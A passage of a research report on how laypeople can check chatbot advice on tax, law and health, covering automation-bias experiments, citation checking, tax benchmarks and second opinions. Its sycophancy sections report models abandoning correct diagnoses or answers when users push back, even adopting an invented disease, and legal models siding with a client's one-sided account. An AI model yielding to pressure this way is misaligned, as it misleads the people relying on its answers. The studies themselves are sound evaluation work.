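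Patients lack the physicians' medical knowledge and usually their AI training, so they will probably find the same errors harder to catch. The mammogram study supports this, because the least experienced radiologists lost the most accuracy. But patients' scores might fall less than the physicians' did, because patients would get fewer cases right to begin with. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi and colleagues later tested whether showing physicians ratings from three other AI models would help.

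### When following the AI makes sense

Shaw and Nave acknowledge that deferring to an AI is often reasonable, as do Marcoccia and colleagues. Someone who has mostly had good answers from a chatbot has some reason to trust the next one. The experiments also exposed people to far more errors than a good system would make. The AI was wrong on about half of Shaw and Nave's problems, in half of the cases given to Qazi's treatment group and on nearly every film question.

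Shaw and Nave's own results support this reply. In their first experiment, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and lowered it by 14 when it was wrong. If people behaved the same way at other error rates, access would help them whenever the chatbot was right more than about 36% of the time. With a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, they would solve about 67% of the problems, compared with 46% alone and 90% if they always asked it and followed its answer.

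In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, physicians trained to use language models scored 27.5 points higher when they could consult one than colleagues using conventional resources, but the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who consulted it. Medical Economics describes a broader pattern in which adding a human checker lowers performance if the AI alone does better than people.

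The *p* / (1 − *p*) test from the beginning of the report leads to a similar conclusion. Participants in Shaw and Nave's first experiment rejected 20.2% of the wrong advice and 7.3% of the right advice, a ratio of 2.8. Overruling the chatbot at those rates helps only if the chatbot is right less than about 73% of the time. Incentives and feedback raised the ratio to 5.4 and the break-even accuracy to 84%. If an AI is right 90% of the time, overruling it helps only when the ratio is above 9, so even the participants with incentives and feedback would do better to follow it every time. The true break-even points are somewhat lower, because in the pooled data about a quarter of the people who rejected wrong advice then gave another wrong answer.

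The reply does not excuse everything the participants did. Nobody had told them how accurate the chatbot was, and their confidence hardly depended on how often it misled them. It makes sense to skip a check when the effort outweighs the possible benefit, but the bat-and-ball answer takes only a few seconds to check: if the ball costs 10 cents, the bat costs $1.10 and the total is $1.20.

People who always follow an accurate AI also accept all of its errors, so it still helps to refer doubtful answers to a competent checker. If the AI gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, people who doubted its answers at the rates in the first experiment would refer 86 answers and catch 20 of the 100 errors, or about one error for every four checks. With incentives and feedback, they would refer about 113 answers and catch 42 errors, or one for every 2.7 checks.

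These calculations assume that people catch the same share of errors when errors are rare. They would probably catch fewer, because a long run of good answers gives them a reason to relax. Dratsch and colleagues made the first ten suggestions correct so that the radiologists would trust the system.

### What helps, and what it costs

Making people reject more AI advice is easy, but a remedy must also leave them willing to accept correct advice. Two experiments measured both effects for remedies that a chatbot company or school could realistically use.

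Besides the jars, Bo and colleagues gave their participants two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Everyone answered alone, saw AI advice that was wrong about half the time, and answered again. The control group saw the plain advice. A second group saw the advice with a disclaimer reminding them to verify it, and a third saw it with the model's lowest-confidence words highlighted in red or pink. The last group saw an argument that implied the answer without stating it.

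In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 36 Estonian high school students eight math puzzles, with ChatGPT advice that was wrong on four of them. Some students first spent about four minutes reading about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it well. The others read only a short introduction.

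The table compares these remedies with Shaw and Nave's incentives and feedback. Each cell gives the figure without and then with the remedy. The last column gives the break-even accuracy, though the true figures are again somewhat lower. The LSAT figures cover only cases where a person's first answer differed from the AI's.

| Remedy | Wrong advice followed | Right advice rejected | Break-even AI accuracy |
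| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incentives and feedback (Shaw and Nave) | 80% → 58% | 12% → 8% | 62% → 84% |
| Disclaimer (Bo and colleagues, LSAT) | 56% → 44% | 34% → 29% | 56% → 66% |
| Highlighted uncertainty (Bo and colleagues, LSAT) | 56% → 38% | 34% → 48% | 56% → 56% |
| Implied answer (Bo and colleagues, LSAT) | 56% → 37% | 34% → 42% | 56% → 60% |
| Short training text (Puppart and Aru) | 56% → 49% | 19% → 37% | 70% → 58% |

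Combining incentives with feedback helped people most and did not make them reject more right advice. Shaw and Nave did not test the two separately, but money alone seems to help less. In two of the film experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues paid participants 10 cents for each correct answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one. With these stakes, people with AI went from about 10% of answers correct to 17% in one experiment and from 11% to 16% in the other. People without AI who faced the same stakes got 33% and 27% right. Because the AI was almost always wrong, these experiments cannot show whether money would also make people reject good advice.

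Feedback therefore probably produced much of the effect in Shaw and Nave's experiment, and it is the part non-experts are least likely to get in practice. A person with a real tax bill already has a financial incentive to get the answer right, but nobody tells them a few seconds later whether they did.

**Displayed uncertainty** made people more cautious but no better at telling right advice from wrong. With highlighting, they followed wrong advice 18 points less often but rejected right advice 14 points more often, though the second change could be due to chance. The break-even accuracy did not change. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) also lists showing an AI's uncertainty as having no effect on appropriate reliance.

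A system can also stay silent on some questions. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested this with personal finance decisions in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*. When the AI gave advice only some of the time, people who considered themselves knowledgeable were more willing to accept it, but people who rated their own expertise as low tended to accept less of it. All the advice was sound, and the AI withheld it at random. A more reticent AI would therefore probably lead less confident users to reject more of the good advice it gives.

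The plain disclaimer did surprisingly well on the LSAT questions, where it was the only one of Bo's remedies to significantly improve the balance between following right and wrong advice. It did not do so for the jars, and the LSAT result rests on two questions. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites the experiment as evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behavior. That fits the jars better than the LSAT questions, where behavior did change. Stronger warnings may backfire. Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau found that urging people to distrust an AI did not improve their performance at classifying images and tended to worsen it, according to TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*

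Training, which consisted of a four-minute text, had the worst result in the table. It nearly doubled the share of right advice that students rejected, and the small drop in how much wrong advice they followed could easily be due to chance. Students who spent longer deciding tended to reject more of both right and wrong advice. The study had only 36 students and used a very short text, so it is weak evidence of what a proper course could achieve. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that AI literacy teaching improved how students used a language model in a science task.

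Some evidence supports answering before seeing the AI's advice, but how much it helps is hard to say. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function because it makes people think before they can accept a suggestion. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), such methods reduce automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations do, but three of them failed in a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Bo's experiment cannot measure the effect because all the groups answered first. When the AI's wrong answer contradicted their own, people in the control group still switched to it 56% of the time.

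Answering a question before consulting the AI takes little effort, and it at least shows users when the AI has changed their mind. A tenant who wrote down that the landlord had to return the deposit, and then read the opposite from a chatbot, has a specific disagreement to look up. Answering first helps less when the person has no view at all, such as on whether an unfamiliar tax credit applies to them.

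## Checking an answer against sources and figures

A person who doubts a chatbot's answer can check part of it without any training. Most people can check whether a cited source exists and, if they have time to read it, can largely check whether it supports the claim. Checking whether the source is still in force is generally harder, especially for court decisions, though tax rates are fairly easy to check. The hardest check is whether the source applies to the person's own facts, because the person has to know which of those facts matter.

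### The four checks in law and medicine

Chatbots sometimes produce hallucinated citations, which are references to a case, rule or study that does not exist or does not support the claim. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, describe examples from American court filings. One self-represented plaintiff cited a 1974 case called *Graham v. Nyquist*, which does not exist. Anyone can search for a case by name in CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions. They should look up the volume and page number too, because an AI sometimes attaches a real number to the wrong name. One reference to *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* carried the number of an unrelated case, *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

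The second check is to read the source and see whether it supports the claim. In a federal case in Pennsylvania, a lawyer cited a real decision, *Blackwell v. Eskin*, for a point about defamation that the decision does not contain. A non-expert can search an opinion for a quotation in seconds, but a paraphrase is harder to check because the reader has to distinguish what the court decided from what one side argued or a dissenting judge wrote.

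Checking whether a case is still good law is harder still. CourtListener has no information on this, and the commercial databases that do can charge up to $100 per query. Asking a chatbot is risky because chatbots often miss changes in the law. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested three chatbots on 60 contract disputes under Indian law. On basic questions about forming a contract, they were right 80% to 100% of the time. On ten disputes involving a 2018 reform and related newer rulings, ChatGPT was right in seven, Perplexity in six and Meta AI in five. Meta AI still reported an average confidence of 9.1 out of 10. Perplexity searches the web before it answers, so access to the current law was evidently not enough, though ten cases is a small sample.

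The case of the tenant with the dog, from the study by Schneiders and colleagues, shows why the fourth check is the hardest. The tenant could have searched the lease for a clause allowing changes only in writing, but GPT-4o had not told them that such a clause would matter.

Suppose a chatbot advises a healthy 66-year-old to start taking daily aspirin to prevent a first heart attack, and cites the US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel that publishes recommendations for doctors. These recommendations are free online, and the patient can find the relevant ones in a few minutes. In 2016 the panel advised people in their sixties at higher risk to decide individually, which gives the chatbot's claim some support. In 2022 it replaced that advice with a recommendation against starting aspirin for this purpose at 60 or older.

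The fourth check also matters here, because the 2022 recommendation covers only people without known cardiovascular disease. A patient who has already had a heart attack, reads it and stops taking aspirin could be making a dangerous mistake. Someone who has never had a heart attack but whose scan once showed narrowed arteries may not realize that the recommendation doesn't apply to them.

### Tests of tax chatbots

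A tax total is harder to check than a citation, because no official page lists a particular person's refund. The filer has to check the steps that produced it. Tax should still be the easiest of the three fields to check, since the answers are often numbers and the rules are public.

In early 2026, the New York Times gave Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok eight fictional tax situations from the training materials of TaxSlayer, a tax-filing service. The chatbots missed the correct refund or bill by an average of more than $2,000, according to the article reprinted in The Star's *A word to the wise*. They did better when the reporters used the most advanced models, sorted each fact under the right tax form and uploaded the forms. But a person who sorts the facts that way has already done much of the fourth check. The chatbots did well on simple questions and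 at explaining a complicated form in plain language.

NerdWallet, a personal finance website, had three employees each put the same seven questions to ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity, which produced 63 transcripts. Woock reports in *What AI Gets Right (and Very Wrong) About Taxes* that the chatbots answered three questions from an official practice quiz for tax preparers almost perfectly. They did worse on four open-ended questions from fictional filers, who gave some of their details only if the chatbot asked.

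A filer could have caught several of the errors. One answer was off by nearly $3,000 on the standard deduction, the fixed amount that most American filers subtract from their income. The correct figure is on the IRS website. Another answer offered an expired tax credit for a new electric car, which the filer would have needed the third check to catch. Other answers named the wrong state to file in, which most people would notice. But on several occasions a chatbot assumed that the filer was single and never mentioned the alternatives, so married filers could not see that there was an assumption to correct.

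Woock thinks these filers would probably have been fine, because tax software or an accountant would have caught the errors at filing time. Planning advice is riskier, since a mistake may go unnoticed for years. When a chatbot is used to extract a figure from a long document, a common use, Woock's NerdWallet colleague Sam Taube recommends searching the document for that figure. This confirms that the figure is there, but not that the chatbot put it on the right line.

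The British government's chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, is a useful test of how much good sources help. It launched in May 2026 and answers only from the government's own guidance, which runs to more than 80,000 pages. Its users therefore have little reason to worry about invented or outdated sources. In the government's testing, it was 90% accurate across all topics.

The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes tax guidance for people who cannot afford an adviser, tried it that month with common tax questions. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes a good answer about whether £5,000 of bank interest requires a tax return. When asked about giving a house to a sister, however, the chatbot said no capital gains tax would arise. But HMRC, the tax authority, generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so there may be a large bill. LITRG suspected that accuracy on tax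 was below 90%, although its sample was small. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) points out that the chatbot does not draw on HMRC's manuals, the more detailed guidance for HMRC staff.

LITRG also asked the chatbot whether someone with a £33,000 pension had to give back their winter fuel payment, a heating benefit for older people. It answered no, which is right if the pension is the person's only income. But the £35,000 limit applies to total taxable income, so a pensioner who also earns £3,000 from a part-time job is over it. The chatbot went on to recommend checking the limit and linked to the guidance, so a user who read to the end could have found the problem by adding up their income.

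The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) chatbot, which gives prewritten responses to people who owe tax or have not filed, has different faults. In March 2025, auditors from the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) followed 206 paths through its menus and found 29 responses that needed improvement, such as broken links or a form without instructions. They also typed in 53 search terms, and 44 of them got an inadequate response or none. Some terms produced computer code. According to TIGTA's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), the IRS had never assessed the chatbot's accuracy. The chatbot asked users whether the information had helped, but the IRS did not collect their replies. The IRS says it has since fixed the broken links and the weak responses to search terms.

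A broken link wastes a taxpayer's time but is less likely to mislead them than a fluent wrong answer about a gifted house. Asking the tax authority's staff is not a sure way to check an answer either. Inspectors who visited IRS offices unannounced during the 2025 filing season failed to get full help on 30 of 91 visits (Bramwell, 2026, *TIGTA Made 91 Surprise Visits to IRS Taxpayer Assistance Centers*). Some offices were closed or turned them away, and at others staff gave incomplete or inaccurate answers. The published forms and instructions are usually a better source for a rule than a chatbot or office staff.

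### A landlord's £1,000

The consumer organization Which? asked GOV.UK Chat about tax on rent. The chatbot correctly replied that the first £1,000 is tax-free, but left out that landlords must choose between this allowance and deducting their actual expenses.

Suppose a landlord collects £10,000 in rent, spends £3,000 on repairs and insurance, and pays tax at 20%. After reading the chatbot's answer, the landlord might reasonably assume that they can deduct the £1,000 as well as the expenses.

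| Deduction | Taxable rent | Tax |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Allowance and expenses (not permitted) | £6,000 | £1,200 |
| Allowance only | £9,000 | £1,800 |
| Expenses only | £7,000 | £1,400 |

The right choice is to deduct only the expenses and pay £1,400. A landlord who deducts both the expenses and the allowance underpays by £200. One who deducts only the allowance, because the chatbot mentioned no other deduction, overpays by £400.

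The first three checks expose neither mistake, because the guidance exists, it confirms the £1,000 allowance, and the allowance is in force. The landlord finds the problem only at the fourth check, by reading the allowance's conditions and comparing them with their own records. Redoing the chatbot's arithmetic would not help, because £10,000 minus £4,000 is £6,000.

A non-expert can do this check, since they know what they spent and the guidance explains the choice. The check gets harder when a second rule applies. If £1,000 of the £3,000 were mortgage interest, the taxable rent would be £8,000 rather than £7,000, because residential landlords can't deduct that interest as an ordinary expense. They get a tax credit worth 20% of it instead. This landlord would still owe £1,400, but one who pays tax at 40% would owe £200 more than if the interest were deductible. The chatbot left this rule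 out too, and a landlord who has always thought of the mortgage as a cost of the property has no obvious reason to look it up.

### Newer models

Stronger models have since replaced the ones that the newspaper and NerdWallet tested, and researchers now score models on whole returns. In July 2025, the best model on *TaxCalcBench* (2025), a set of 51 test returns, got 32% of them completely right. Many of its errors were only a few dollars, because models often applied percentages where the real calculation uses a lookup table. Others were more serious, such as misjudging who qualifies for the child tax credit.

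Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) ran newer models on the benchmark for the 2025 tax year and published the results in *Law And Order* in October. The table shows the share of returns each model got completely right.

| Model | Without web search | With web search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 | 38% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40% | 64% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40% | 48% |

Web search helped every model, probably in part because Congress had changed several figures for that year. Even with it, the best model got a third of the tax returns wrong. It filled in 89% of the boxes correctly, but a mistake in one box can carry through to the final tax owed.

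Han and colleagues got much better results by having GPT-6 translate the tax forms and their instructions into a computer program, which the researchers' system corrected against returns with known answers. The finished program got all 51 test returns right. Conventional tax software also runs on fixed rules, so a filer can check a chatbot's total by entering the same facts into it. If the totals differ, the filer can compare the two calculations line by line. If they agree, the arithmetic is probably right, but both could rest on the same wrong fact.

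DAPLab's *TaxLab*, a Columbia University benchmark, partly measures how well an AI finds missing facts. Its 55 fictional returns leave out some facts, which the AI has to get by asking a simulated taxpayer. Claude Fable 5.1 got the final result right in 81.8% of cases. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest share of returns with every key entry right, at 64.0%. Real taxpayers would probably be harder to work with, because they misunderstand questions and forget things.

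Applying the rules seems to be harder than calculating for AIs as well as for people. On Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench*, which covers corporate tax research, the top scores in September 2026 were 88% for calculations and 71% for questions about audits, penalties and appeals, which include working out which rules and rulings apply. No model answered even half of the questions fully correctly. Corporate tax is more complicated than a household's return, so the scores are weak evidence about personal tax, but the order of difficulty matches that of the four checks.

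### How people check in practice

Most people who write about using AI for a legal problem don't mention checking its advice. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) studied 153 such accounts posted on Reddit between January 2023 and January 2026. Only 17.3% of the writers reported checking the advice themselves, for example against an official source, with a professional or by comparing chatbots, and 19.6% asked other Reddit users to look at it while they could still change course. At least 63% mentioned neither.

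Some of the majority who didn't mention checking may have done so, so the true share who acted on unchecked advice could be lower. People who post on Reddit are also not typical of everyone with a legal problem. Still, some people missed errors that the easiest check would have caught. One person nearly failed to notify a defendant of a lawsuit because the chatbot had made up a court's address.

Skipping the check often seemed to do no harm. Among the writers who described a clear result, good outcomes outnumbered bad ones by about 20 to one. This is weak evidence that the advice was sound, because people like to share successes. Also, 77% had used AI to draft documents, and a formal letter can work even if its legal argument is poor. One landlord waived a fee within minutes of receiving such a letter. After a success like that, people have little reason to look up the law next time.

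Encountering errors may lead people to check more. John and colleagues also surveyed 380 Indian law students. Those who had come across fabricated citations several times rated how often they checked citations at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had never come across one. The difference could also arise because students who check more find more fabrications.

Legal forums are a better place than AI forums to ask strangers to check advice, although posts there get fewer reactions. The 153 accounts drew 5,341 reactions. In legal forums, 66% of the comments from people discussed the substance of the problem, compared with 11% in forums about AI. A post in a legal forum got an average of 2.5 reactions, while one in an AI forum got 38.4.

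### Tools that check citations

AI can do some of the checking. Liu and colleagues took excerpts from real appeal briefs, planted errors in half of them, and added AI-written case summaries, most of which were wrong. They then had AI agents look for the errors using CourtListener and the web. GPT-5 found 84% of the errors, but only 41% of the passages it flagged were wrong. Claude Code, an Anthropic agent running Opus 4.8, found 63% of the errors, and 76% of the passages it flagged were wrong.

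The tools were best at the first check, where all but the weakest model found more than 80% of the nonexistent cases and mismatched names. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, by the same researchers, explains that a database lookup can detect these errors, while detecting a misquotation or a misstated ruling requires the text of the opinion. GPT-5 had the most trouble with wrong page references, finding only 53% of them, largely because free databases often lack the official page numbers.

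Gaps in the databases also cause false alarms. The test included 132 genuine citations that were missing from CourtListener. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66% of them, and GPT-5 flagged 25%. About a quarter of the citations in the benchmark contained an error, and in a document with fewer errors, a larger share of the flags would be false. A litigant who deletes every flagged citation could lose good authorities, so it is better to treat a flag as a reason to look up the case or ask a law librarian.

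Confirming that a cited case exists is easier in some countries than in others. Canada has a free database, CanLII, with nearly complete coverage of court decisions since 2001. One Canadian tribunal said that checking a case takes only "a simple search on CanLII". Americans who represent themselves have no free equivalent.

AI does well on the second check if it has the full text of the source. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) gave seven models complete opinions from New York's highest court and asked whether each opinion supported a particular claim. The best model was right 97% of the time. The seven models together wrongly accepted 4.3% of the claims that the opinion contradicted, but 15.4% of those it did not address. Sometimes a model accepted a claim because it was true in general, even though the opinion did not contain it. A user can guard against this by asking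 the tool for the exact passage that supports the claim and searching for it in the opinion.

The third check requires a database that tracks later rulings, and the free American database doesn't track them. Even a perfect legal database would not be enough for the fourth, because a citation checker compares a document with its sources, and the person's circumstances may be in neither. If the landlord used a citation checker on the chatbot's answer, the tool would find the guidance and confirm the £1,000 allowance, but it would have no information about the £3,000 spent on repairs and insurance. A better tool could ask about expenses, as the AIs in TaxLab had to do, but it would then be giving its own advice, and the landlord would have to check whether it had asked about everything that mattered.

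## Getting a second opinion from a chatbot or a professional

People who cannot settle a doubt by reading the sources can seek a second opinion. Challenging the same chatbot is free but reveals little, because chatbots often change an answer just to agree with the user. Disagreement from a second chatbot is a better warning, though it does not show which is right. A professional can often settle the question, but many people cannot afford one or see one in time.

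### Pressing the same chatbot

When a user doubts an answer and asks the chatbot whether it is sure, the reply is hard to interpret because models tend to agree with the user. This tendency, called sycophancy, can include giving up a right answer when challenged. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and raters tend to favor agreeable answers over correct ones, according to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026).

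*The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on nine models, using 1,391 medical cases. Each model listed its five most likely diagnoses. Another AI then played the patient for three more turns without adding any medical information. The table shows how often the top diagnosis had changed by the end for the two models that free users of Claude and ChatGPT were most likely to get.

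| What the simulated patient did | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asked practical follow-up questions | 7.8% | 20.2% |
| Expressed vague doubt | 48.4% | 63.3% |
| Argued for a plausible but wrong diagnosis | 29.5% | 41.5% |

Expressing a vague feeling that something was off changed more diagnoses than arguing for a specific wrong one. Diagnoses made with high confidence were only partly protected. After hearing vague doubt, Claude Sonnet 5 gave up 42% of the diagnoses it had rated 5 out of 5 for confidence.

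In one conversation, Google's Gemma 3 correctly diagnosed silicosis, a lung disease caused by dust, in a man who had worked in glass manufacturing for 20 years. The patient said silicosis would destroy his life and asked whether it could be "Vorliera syndrome", a disease the researchers had made up. Gemma moved the invented disease to the top of its list. The newer commercial models did much better. Claude Sonnet 5 never adopted an invented disease, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 2.8% of conversations.

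These figures count every change, including improvements, and the researchers had switched off the models' extended reasoning. Other tests have found that models give way less often. *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.2 million trials on five models that anyone can download. When a user challenged a right answer with a false claim, the models adopted the claim 7% of the time, ranging from 0.4% to 14% by model. This rate is probably lower partly because it counts only switches to the user's own claim. The models gave way more often to users who claimed to be physicians (9%) than to self-described laypeople (5%), so a patient who poses as a doctor to be taken seriously may get worse answers.

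The tests also give conflicting results about which kind of pressure matters most. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" changed only 4% to 11% of answers, while explicit false claims changed 15% to 34%. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* reports that moving one instruction within a test reversed the comparison between two models. A published sycophancy ranking is therefore a weak basis for choosing a chatbot.

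### What a changed answer tells the user

To interpret a changed answer, a user needs to know how often a chatbot corrects wrong answers when challenged and how often it abandons right ones. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured both on small open models, using multiple-choice questions and a challenge that gave no reasons. On a broad exam-style test, Qwen3-4B corrected 43% of its wrong answers and abandoned 14% of its right ones, which raised its accuracy by 5.7 points from 66%. When Lee cut its replies off after roughly a paragraph, it corrected only 12% of its wrong answers, and the challenge no longer helped. It therefore seems worthwhile to let a chatbot reason at length before it answers.

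*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports nearly the opposite. Under pressure, the two models dropped 42% and 43% of their right answers and corrected only 12.5% and 14% of their wrong ones.

Lee's rule for when a challenge helps is the same *p* / (1 − *p*) test, applied to a model checking its own answers. For a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, the last column of the table shows what share of its changes between right and wrong answers would be improvements, at three sets of measured rates.

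| Model and questions | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers dropped | Changes that are improvements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, exam-style questions | 43% | 14% | 26% |
| Qwen3-4B, school science questions | 50% | 4% | 60% |
| Qwen model in the second study | 12.5% | 42% | 3% |

So a changed answer could be an improvement 3% of the time or 60% of the time, and users do not know which rates apply to their chatbot and question. The change may justify a further check, but it is a poor reason to adopt the new answer. An unchanged answer is not very reassuring either. On yes-no questions, at the rates in the first row, an answer that the chatbot keeps when challenged is right about 93% of the time, up from 90%.

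A model that rightly abandons an answer can also replace it with another wrong one. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026), a Claude model corrected 12% to 24% of its wrong answers when questioned about them and replaced 20% to 29% with new wrong answers.

Giving a chatbot new information corrects more errors than questioning its answer. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) retested a small model on 81 factual questions it had answered wrongly twice. Asking several more times fixed two of the errors, and starting a new chat fixed none. Supplying the right answer fixed 75% to 95%, depending on the wording. A sentence from a reference text also fixed most such errors if it contained the answer, but few if it did not. However, the models Tran tested also often followed wrong answers from the user.

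Some stronger models are better at telling good suggestions from bad. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on medical questions. After first declining to pick an answer, GPT-5.2 adopted correct suggestions 89% to 93% of the time and incorrect ones 4% to 21% of the time. Many of the other models adopted correct and incorrect suggestions about equally often.

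A taxpayer who suspects that a chatbot is using an old income limit should paste in the current official page instead of just objecting. By then the taxpayer has already found the limit, but the chatbot can still help apply it.

Sycophancy can also affect the first answer, before anyone has challenged it. According to *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultations, models often accept the client's account of a dispute and then build legal support for it. A tenant who writes that the landlord is breaking the law may get a persuasive argument for a claim that nobody has examined. Asking again in a new chat, with both sides described neutrally, at least removes the one-sided framing.

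Users may not notice when a chatbot disagrees with them. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports that crowdworkers sometimes read a model's correction of a false claim as agreement or as neutral. Models tend to surround corrections with hedges and affirming phrases, so it helps to ask for a plain yes or no before the explanation.

### Asking a different chatbot

A second chatbot has no earlier answer to defend or abandon. The user keeps that advantage by asking the original question without mentioning the first one's answer. In the study by Manoranjan and colleagues, one simulated patient persuaded some models to adopt a wrong diagnosis by claiming that other AIs had reached it.

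Suppose two AIs are each right 90% of the time on yes-no questions, and someone asks both the same 1,000 questions. The first gets 100 wrong. If their errors are independent, the second gets 90 of those 100 right, so disagreement exposes 90% of the first AI's errors. The second AI also wrongly disagrees with 90 of the first one's 900 right answers. They agree on the other 820 questions, and 810 of those answers are right.

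In practice, AI systems tend to share errors more often than chance would produce. Suppose the second AI repeats 60 of the first one's 100 errors. Disagreement now exposes only the other 40. The second AI still makes 100 errors in total, so its remaining 40 are on questions the first got right. The two agree on 920 of the 1,000 questions, and 860 of those shared answers are right.

| | Independent errors | Second AI repeats 60% of errors |
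| --- | --- | --- |
| First AI's errors exposed | 90% | 40% |
| Agreed answers that are right | 98.8% | 93.5% |
| Accuracy after always switching to the second AI | 90% | 90% |
| Checks per error caught, if disagreements go to a competent checker | 2 | 2 |

Switching to the second AI gains nothing in either case, because each AI is right in half of the disagreements. But a disagreement is a good reason to seek a better check. The person in the opening example, who relied on suspicion alone, needed 5.5 checks to catch each error. At $100 per check, using the second AI lowers the cost of catching an error from $550 to $200.

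Correlation between the AIs' errors does not change that trade-off, but it leaves more errors among the answers on which the AIs agree, where the user has no particular reason to check. If a perfect checker resolved every disagreement, the user would end up with 990 right answers if the errors were independent and 940 if they were correlated.

### How often AIs share errors

Real pairs of models differ widely in how often they make the same mistake. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer, as a share of the cases in which at least one is wrong. On difficult science questions, four pairs of models scored from 0.021 to 0.465. The independent case above would score 0.05 and the correlated one 0.43, so the example covers most of the measured range. The comparison is rough, because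 the science questions had more than two possible answers and not all of the models were right 90% of the time.

In law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions without web access. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, although each question had three wrong options. A majority vote of all 15 was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

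Majority voting beat 11 of the 15 models, so a user who doesn't know which chatbot is best on Colombian law would do better with the vote than with a model picked at random. The researchers conclude that voting does not help, which is true for someone who already knows which model is best. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, so the majority often outvoted a model that had the right answer.

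Choosing chatbots from two different companies does not guarantee independent errors. In the Colombian test, Claude Opus 4.5's answers were more like Gemini's than like Claude Sonnet 4.5's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which covers older models, reports that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, despite having no publicly stated connection. It also found that more accurate models tended to share more of their errors. So although more accurate models make fewer mistakes, a second one may be less likely to expose the mistakes the first one does make.

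The user can also cause both chatbots to make the same mistake by omitting a relevant fact. If a landlord asks two of them about the £1,000 allowance without mentioning expenses, both may fail to say that the landlord could deduct expenses instead. Benchmarks do not measure this problem because they give every model a complete question. Asking each chatbot what other information it needs partly addresses the problem.

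Few people seem to compare chatbots on legal problems. In 15 of the 153 Reddit accounts that Owens and colleagues studied, the writer described asking several models the same question. One writer had the models "argue with each other" to find errors and omissions, an informal version of assigning AIs to opposite sides.

### What people do with a second opinion

In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) asked people to judge whether 20 movie reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI that was right on 15 of them. Participants who also saw a second opinion on every review were less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong but more likely to reject it when it was right, and their accuracy was not significantly different. Labeling the second opinion as another AI's rather than a person's made no clear difference.

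When the second opinions mostly agreed with the AI, over-reliance fell by 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by 6. At those rates, showing a second opinion every time helps only if the AI is right less than about 66% of the time.

In their last experiment, Lu and colleagues let participants decide when to ask for a second opinion, and only about a third ever did. Where the opinions mostly agreed with the AI, those who asked at least once followed 47% of its wrong answers, compared with 61% for similar people who did not have the option. They did not reject significantly more right answers. However, the comparison included only 31 matched pairs, and the rise in accuracy from 69% to 73% could be due to chance. Participants who had the option still rejected more right answers overall when those who never used it were included.

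When the second opinions mostly disagreed with the AI, people who asked for them also rejected more of the AI's right answers. Those advisers agreed with the AI on only about 30% of the reviews. Since the AI was right on 75%, the advisers could have been right on at most 55%, barely better than guessing. Opinions that mostly agreed with the AI may have worked better simply because they came from more competent people.

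A system can also collect the second opinions itself. In June 2026, Qazi and colleagues reported a trial in which 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with the help of AI suggestions, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. A traffic light beside the suggestions summarized ratings from three models of different families, and another cue showed the physicians how accurate the AI was. Together, the two cues raised scores by 7.6 percentage points. In the same group's earlier trial, planted errors in half the cases lowered physicians' scores by 14 points. The cues may therefore have recovered about half of such a loss, although comparing separate trials is risky.

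It is unknown whether a traffic light would help non-experts. A physician who sees a red light can reason through the symptoms again, while a patient mostly learns that something may be wrong. That would be enough if the patient then went to a doctor, but some patients might ignore the light, and others might reject good advice because of it. If all the models share an error, a green light could make a patient more confident in it. Lu's participants were members of the public, but judging a movie review takes no special knowledge, so the results do not show whether a light would help non-experts in law, tax or medicine.

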